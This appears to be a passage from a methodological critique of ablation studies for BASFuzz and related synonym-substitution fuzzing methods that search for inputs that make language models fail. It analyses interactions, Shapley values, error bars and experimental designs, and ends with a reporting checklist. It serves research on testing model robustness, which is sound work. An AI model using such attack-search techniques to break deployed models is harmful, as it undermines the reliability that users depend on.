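Adding an arm that runs plain beam search with WordNet synonyms would show whether the effects of the search space and the loop depend on each other. If the effects simply add up, the new arm should succeed on about 42% of Czech seeds, 56% of German and 52% of Russian. A lower rate would mean each helps less when the other is present, and a higher rate would mean each helps more.

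#### What the WordNet arm may measure

Xiao and colleagues describe traditional WordNet as limited to English. If they used that version, the WordNet arm could change almost nothing in a Czech, German or Russian sentence and would mainly edit the English instruction. The same would apply to ABS. The loss of 8.5 to 12.6 points would then come mostly from the arm's inability to edit the sentence, and would be weak evidence of the quality of WordNet's synonyms.

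This problem affects two other arms less. One keeps the multilingual WordNet but no longer uses the embedding model to choose the closest words, and loses 5.8 points on Czech, 2.0 on German and 5.7 on Russian. The other takes neighbours from GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, and loses 3.4, 4.7 and 6.8 points respectively.

The GloVe arm is also the fastest. On Czech it took 224 seconds per success, compared with 284 for BASFuzz, although it used 61 more queries. The paper gives 61 as the average difference, but that is the figure for Czech alone, and the average over the three languages is 39. GloVe might suit a tester whose main constraint is time, but not one who pays by the query.

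#### How far the split extends

The loop matters more in the comparison with MORPHEUS, the strongest rival overall. On Phi-4, MORPHEUS averages 61.6% over the three languages, plain beam search in BASFuzz's space averages 60.3%, and BASFuzz averages 69.1%. Without its two loop components, BASFuzz would not have beaten MORPHEUS on this model. This gives some support to the claim about methodological innovations, although MORPHEUS changes far more words and searches a different space.

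The split on Phi-4 cannot hold for every model. On Mistral, BASFuzz leads ABS by an average of 5.5 points, less than the 8.7 points that annealing and adaptive width add on Phi-4. Either these two components add less on Mistral, or the rest of BASFuzz does worse there than ABS.

### Dividing the loop's 9.87 points

The ablation has an arm for every combination of annealing and adaptive width. On Czech, the success rates are:

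| | Fixed width | Adaptive width |
|---|---|---|
| Without annealing | 54.73% | 56.72% |
| With annealing | 57.66% | 64.60% |

Annealing alone adds 2.92 points and adaptive width alone adds 1.98, which makes 4.91 before rounding. Together they add 9.87. The remaining 4.96 points are the *interaction*, the part of a joint gain that exceeds the sum of the separate gains. If v₀ is the success rate with neither component, v_A with annealing, v_W with adaptive width and v_AW with both, then

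interaction = v_AW − v_A − v_W + v₀.

A negative interaction would mean that the components overlap, for example because both find the same failures. Some overlap is normal. Plain beam search fails to break 45.3% of seeds. Annealing alone breaks the equivalent of 6.5% of these, and adaptive width alone breaks 4.4%. If these were independent chances of success, the two together would break 10.6% of the remaining seeds and raise the overall success rate to 59.5%, which is lower than the 64.6% the full method reaches.

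Removing components gives different figures from adding them. BASFuzz loses 7.89 points without annealing and 6.95 without adaptive width. These losses total about 14.8 points, 1.5 times the whole gain, because removing either component also removes the effect of their interaction. Reporting only removals can therefore make every component look responsible for most of the improvement.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid counting the interaction twice. A component's Shapley value is the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the components could arrive. With two components there are only two orders:

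- If annealing comes first, it gains 2.92 and adaptive width then gains 6.95.
- If adaptive width comes first, it gains 1.98 and annealing then gains 7.89.

The Shapley value of annealing is (2.92 + 7.89)/2 = 5.41, and that of adaptive width is (6.95 + 1.98)/2 = 4.46. Shapley values always sum to the total gain. With two components, each one's value is its separate gain plus half of the interaction.

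The same calculations for all three languages give:

| Percentage points | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 9.87 | 8.53 | 7.85 |
| Annealing alone | 2.92 | 4.92 | 3.42 |
| Adaptive width alone | 1.98 | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| Interaction | 4.96 | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| Loss without annealing | 7.89 | 6.95 | 6.61 |
| Loss without adaptive width | 6.95 | 3.60 | 4.44 |
| Shapley value of annealing | 5.41 | 5.94 | 5.01 |
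| Shapley value of adaptive width | 4.46 | 2.59 | 2.84 |

A developer who has time to add only one component to a plain beam search needs the separate gains, and would choose annealing in all three languages. Someone who already runs BASFuzz and wants to simplify it needs the losses from removal. On German, removing adaptive width causes the smaller loss, 3.60 points.

Shapley values are useful for dividing credit, for instance to compare components across several papers, but they do not predict the effect of any single change. Adding annealing to any one of these programs would not produce a gain of exactly 5.41 points. The values would also change if the ablation included more components or started from another baseline.

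### Two components without their own arm

BASFuzz also uses elitism, which usually keeps the best text, and weighted sampling of the others. Xiao and colleagues include no arm that removes only elitism or only weighted sampling. They call the arm without annealing or adaptive width "standard beam search", which normally has neither elitism nor random sampling. They do not specify whether the two arms between that one and the full method use either.

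This changes the meaning of the 4.96 points. Suppose that elitism and weighted sampling together add E points to any arm that includes them:

| Arms with elitism and weighted sampling | The calculated 4.96 equals |
|---|---|
| Full method only | true interaction + E |
| Full method and both arms in between | true interaction − E |
| Full method and one arm in between | true interaction |
| All four | true interaction |

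If only the full method uses elitism and sampling, they could account for the whole 4.96-point apparent interaction between annealing and adaptive width. If the two arms that add only annealing or only adaptive width also use them, the separate gains are overestimated and the interaction is underestimated. If just one of those two arms uses them, the interaction estimate is correct, but the gain from elitism and sampling is wrongly credited to the component that arm adds.

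The size of the edits suggests that elitism is important. On Czech, BASFuzz changes 3.6% of the words in its successful inputs, while plain beam search changes 9.3%. For a 30-word input, that is about one word compared with nearly three.

In the first round, all four arms should find the same failures, because each starts from the seed and tests the same ten substitutes for the same word. If BASFuzz finds many more failures with a single changed word, it must find the extra ones in later rounds, after returning the higher-ranked words to their original form. In the printed algorithm, only elitism makes this possible, by putting the unchanged seed back in the beam when no candidate improves on it. An ordinary beam search that changes one word per round has to keep an edit to every word it visits.

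This inference depends on input length. If the inputs averaged 60 words, BASFuzz would change about two words per success, and fewer of its failures would need elitism.

The gain from annealing alone is harder to explain. By the printed formulas, the annealing filter should have little effect, yet the annealing-only arm gains between 2.9 and 4.9 points. That arm may also have used weighted sampling or elitism. The code that Xiao and colleagues released should show which components each arm includes, and running it with only elitism switched off would provide the missing measurement of elitism's effect.

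### Error bars for an ablation

Each success rate comes from a limited number of seeds, so every difference between arms has some random error. If n seeds are independent and a share p of them succeed, the standard error of the success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If all the results are independent, six runs of 1,000 seeds give each arm n = 6,000. With p near .6, the standard error of one arm is 0.63 percentage points. The variances of separate arms add, so a difference between two arms has a standard error of 0.63 × √2, or about 0.9 points. The interaction combines four arms and has a standard error of 0.63 × √4, or about 1.3 points. A Shapley value also combines four arms but halves the result, so its standard error is about 0.6 points.

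On these assumptions, the 95% intervals for the interaction are:

| | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4.96 | 2.5 to 7.4 |
| German | 2.02 | −0.3 to 4.4 |
| Russian | 3.20 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The German result is compatible with no interaction. The average interaction over the three languages is 3.4 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.8, so some interaction on Phi-4 is likely if the assumptions hold. Adaptive width alone gives a clear gain only on Czech, where the interval of 0.2 to 3.8 barely excludes zero.

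The data also do not show which component matters more on Czech. The difference between the two Shapley values always equals the difference between the arm with only annealing and the arm with only adaptive width. On Czech this is 0.94 points, about one standard error. Annealing has a clearly larger Shapley value on German, by 3.3 points, and on Russian, by 2.2.

All these intervals may be too narrow. If the six runs reused the same 1,000 seeds, and most seeds gave the same result each time, the effective sample would be closer to 1,000. The standard errors would then grow by a factor of up to √6, to about 2.2 points for a difference and 3.1 for the interaction. The total gain of 9.87 points on Czech would still be clear, but the separate gains and the interaction would not. Xiao and colleagues tested their comparisons with rival methods for significance, but not the ablation.

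#### Using the same seeds in every arm

Running every arm on the same seeds gives narrower intervals, as it does when comparing two methods, and lets researchers calculate the interaction for each seed. An arm's result is 1 if it breaks the seed and 0 if it does not. A seed that only the full method breaks contributes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that every arm except plain beam search breaks contributes 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

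Suppose that, among 1,000 seeds, 70 contribute 1, 20 contribute −1 and the rest contribute 0. The interaction is 5 points, with a standard error of 0.94. If each of the four arms had used a separate sample of 1,000 seeds, the standard error would have been about 3.1. Using the same seeds is more precise because the many seeds that every arm breaks or no arm breaks then contribute exactly 0, whereas in separate samples they add random error.

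Readers cannot tell from the published success rates whether the arms shared their seeds. The full method's rates are identical in the ablation and the main results, so those runs were probably reused. There is one discrepancy in the Russian results, where BASFuzz's perplexity is 62.4 in the main results and 64.4 in the ablation. The ablation figure matches ABFS's perplexity on the same model to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

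### The ablation of ABS

The ABS ablation has the same four-arm design. Its components are backtracking and an adaptive beam width. Xiao and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 13B:

| | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 89.2% | 47.6% | 88.5% |
| With adaptive width only | 92.4% | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| With backtracking only | 94.2% | 66.5% | 91.8% |
| ABS, with both | 96.4% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
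| Interaction | −0.8 points | 3.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Shapley value of backtracking | 4.5 points | 20.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Shapley value of adaptive width | 2.7 points | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |

Backtracking accounts for 62% to 76% of the gain on every dataset. Its effect is largest on AG's News, which has the longest texts. With three runs of 1,000 seeds, no interaction is clearly different from zero, so the two components appear to work roughly independently in ABS.

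This result makes it more important that BASFuzz did not test elitism separately. Backtracking and elitism both put the best text found so far back into the beam. In ABS, backtracking was more valuable than adaptive width. On Financial Phrasebank, it also reduced the share of words changed from 5.4% to 3.2%, while adaptive width alone left it at 5.5%. If elitism had an equally large effect in BASFuzz, it could easily account for the interaction on Czech.

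The ablation also helps explain why ABS beat PWWS, which searches greedily and, like ABS, takes synonyms from WordNet. On AG's News, ABS leads PWWS by 28.6 points on this model, but plain beam search leads it by only 1.7, so the two additions account for nearly all of the lead. On MR, plain beam search is 0.6 points behind PWWS, and ABS is 5.2 ahead with the additions. On Financial Phrasebank, plain beam search accounts for 4.6 of the 11.8 points. Keeping the best text helps a great deal on these datasets, whereas keeping several in a beam appears to help little by itself.

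Adaptive width may also be worth having because it saves queries. On AG's News it reduced queries per success from 688 to 471 without backtracking, and from 728 to 454 with backtracking. Most of its benefit would not have shown up in an ablation that measured only success rates.

The times are harder to interpret. On Financial Phrasebank, backtracking raised the time per success from 898 to 1,828 seconds at a fixed width, with 391 queries in both cases. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra time to maintaining and evaluating the best text. But comparing stored scores takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the cause may be a different load on the computer or queries that were left out of the count. Query counts are a safer basis for comparing these arms.

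#### A limit on edits can look like a weaker search

ABFS, another method from the same group, shows how a constraint can affect such comparisons. Xiao (2025) describes it as a best-first search, which keeps promising texts in a queue and continues from the best of them. It also revises the word ranking based on how recent swaps changed the score. Like ABS, it replaces words with synonyms, but it also limits the share of words that may change.

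The tests of ABS and ABFS used the same five models and three datasets. Over the 15 settings, ABS has an average success rate of 81.5% and ABFS 74.1%. About half of this gap comes from one setting, AG's News with Mistral, where ABS succeeded on 98.1% of seeds with heavy edits, while ABFS succeeded on 43.4% and changed only 0.8% of the words.

Without that setting, ABS's lead falls from 7.3 points to 3.9. The cap on edits may have prevented ABFS from making the heavy changes that worked for ABS. If so, the gap is weak evidence about best-first search. A tester could separate the effect of the cap from that of the search method by running ABS with the same cap and ABFS without it.

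### What random order adds

An ablation can also replace a method's guidance with random choices, as Yoo and colleagues did by running greedy search in random word order.

With no limit on queries, ranking the words by masking raised the success rate in all 15 scenarios, by an average of 4.1 percentage points. The benefit varied greatly with the source of substitutes:

| Source of substitutes | Average gain from ranking | Range over five scenarios |
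|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 3.3 |
| HowNet | 9.4 points | 2.5 to 20.0 |
| WordNet | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 2.2 |

On Yelp reviews with BERT, ranking raised success by 20.0 points in the HowNet space but only 1.4 points in the WordNet space. Whether a study judges ranking essential or drops it could therefore depend on which space it tests.

The same could apply to annealing and adaptive width in BASFuzz, since every loop arm uses BASFuzz's own search space. Three more arms, one with annealing only, one with adaptive width only and one with neither, would complete the comparison for WordNet. Running the plain beam search with the words in random order would show how much of its 54.7% on Czech depends on ranking them.

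### Designs for many components

Testing every combination of k components that can each be on or off takes 2^k arms, so five components need 32 arms and ten need 1,024. Several designs need fewer.

#### Fractional factorials

In a *fractional factorial*, a researcher runs only a balanced selection of the combinations. For BASFuzz, the five factors could be the search space, annealing, adaptive width, elitism and weighted sampling. The researcher could then run only the 16 arms in which an odd number of these are on. These 16 include the full method and the five arms with only one factor on.

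Each component is then on in eight arms and off in the other eight. Its *main effect* is the average success rate in the arms with it minus the average in the arms without it. The design also gives an estimate of each of the ten pairwise interactions. It needs half as many arms as testing every combination, but it cannot distinguish a pairwise interaction from the joint effect of the other three components, so the pairwise estimates rely on these three-way effects being small.

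A researcher can add arms without adding queries. Four arms with 6,000 seeds each make 24,000 tests. Dividing those tests among 16 arms leaves 1,500 seeds per arm, but each main effect estimate still uses all 24,000 tests, so its standard error stays at about 0.6 points. The researcher could then estimate the effects of five components instead of two with the same number of tests.

An eight-arm design is also possible, but it cannot separate main effects from pairwise interactions. This would be risky for BASFuzz because annealing and adaptive width may have an interaction of 5 points.

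#### Ablation paths

Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing Differences between Algorithm Configurations through Ablation*, proposed turning one version of an algorithm into another by making one change at a time. At each step, the researcher tries each remaining change separately and keeps the one that helps most. With five components, this means testing at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 versions besides the original two.

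A path is easy to read, but it credits the whole interaction to whichever component is added later. On Czech, the path from plain beam search to BASFuzz would add annealing first, because beam search scores 57.66% with annealing and 56.72% with adaptive width. Annealing would then be credited with 2.92 points and adaptive width with 6.95. If chance had reversed the order of those two scores, annealing would have been credited with 7.89 points and adaptive width with 1.98. Since the scores differ by only about one standard error, a researcher should report both orders or use Shapley values.

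#### Functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* divides the variation in results among the settings and their interactions. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) applied it to algorithm settings by fitting a statistical model to the results of many runs, which lets the method handle numerical settings such as temperature or maximum beam width.

When every combination has a result, the calculation needs no fitted model. The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues gives success rates for BERT on Yelp in three search spaces. For six search methods (greedy search in random order, greedy search with a mask ranking, full greedy search, beam search with a width of 8, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm), the steps are:

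1. Average all 18 success rates, which gives 63.7%.
2. Average each space over the six methods. The results are 38.4% for embeddings, 62.8% for WordNet and 89.9% for HowNet.
3. Average each method over the three spaces. The results range from 52.0% for random order to 72.9% for particle swarm.
4. Square the distance of each average from 63.7%, weight it by the number of results behind it, and compare the sums with the total variation.

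The search space accounts for 90% of the variation, the search method for 9% and their interaction for 1%. These shares depend on which options the researcher includes. Without HowNet, the space's share falls to 78% and the method's rises to 21%. A component with a small share can still matter. Although the method accounts for 9% of the variation, random order and particle swarm differ by an average of 21 points.

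### Tuning and query counts in each arm

A setting that suits the full method may not suit an arm that lacks one of its components. Xiao and colleagues chose BASFuzz's settings in pilot experiments, presumably with all components present. They do not report the beam width used in the fixed-width arms. If it was 2, BASFuzz's starting width, those arms may have kept too few texts.

Beam width can change success by several points. In Yoo and colleagues' tests of BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised success by 2.7 points, and widening it to 8 added another 1.4. In the BASFuzz ablation, adaptive width alone adds between 1.2 and 2.0 points, a gain that could come from comparing it with a badly chosen fixed width. Tuning every arm equally, as in a fair comparison of whole methods, prevents this.

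A component can also raise the success rate just by using more queries. Adding annealing to plain beam search raised the number of queries per success from 156 to 176 on Czech and from 191 to 221 (16%) on Russian, so part of annealing's separate gain may come from the extra queries. But the full method used slightly fewer queries per success than plain beam search in all three languages.

The number of queries can differ much more between arms on unbroken seeds, which these averages may leave out. For a seed with 20 ranked words and ten substitutes each, a search with a fixed width of 2 can test up to 390 candidates after the ranking, and one with a width of 6 can test up to 1,150. If adaptive width lets the beam grow, it gives the search more attempts as well as a different way to choose them.

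Giving every arm the same query budget makes their success rates comparable. A random-order arm should be allowed to use the queries it saves by not ranking, and a narrow beam that finishes early could restart with different random choices. An arm that still has a lower success rate uses its queries less effectively.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a method with several new components should include:

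- **The contents of each arm.** List the substitutes, constraints, ranking, beam width, selection rule and stopping rule, including any component that stays on in every arm.
- **Arms that separate space from search.** Run the new search in an old space and an old search in the new space, along with the new and old methods themselves.
- **A plain search and a random one.** Both should use the same space and budget as the full method.
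- **Combinations of components.** For two or three components, run them all. For more, use a balanced fraction and state which interactions it cannot separate.
- **Separate gains, losses from removal and interactions.** If the report also gives Shapley values, it should name the baseline and every component that took part in the calculation.
- **Results for each seed.** Use the same seeds in every arm, draw new ones for each run, and give an interval for every difference and interaction.
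- **Tuning.** State how many settings each arm tried, and on which seeds.
- **Success at several query budgets.** Count the queries on unbroken seeds as well.
- **The share of real failures in each arm.** Arms that change more words may produce more false failures, so one correction for the whole method is not enough.
- **More than one model under test.** At minimum, repeat the full method, the plain search and the most important removals on a second model.
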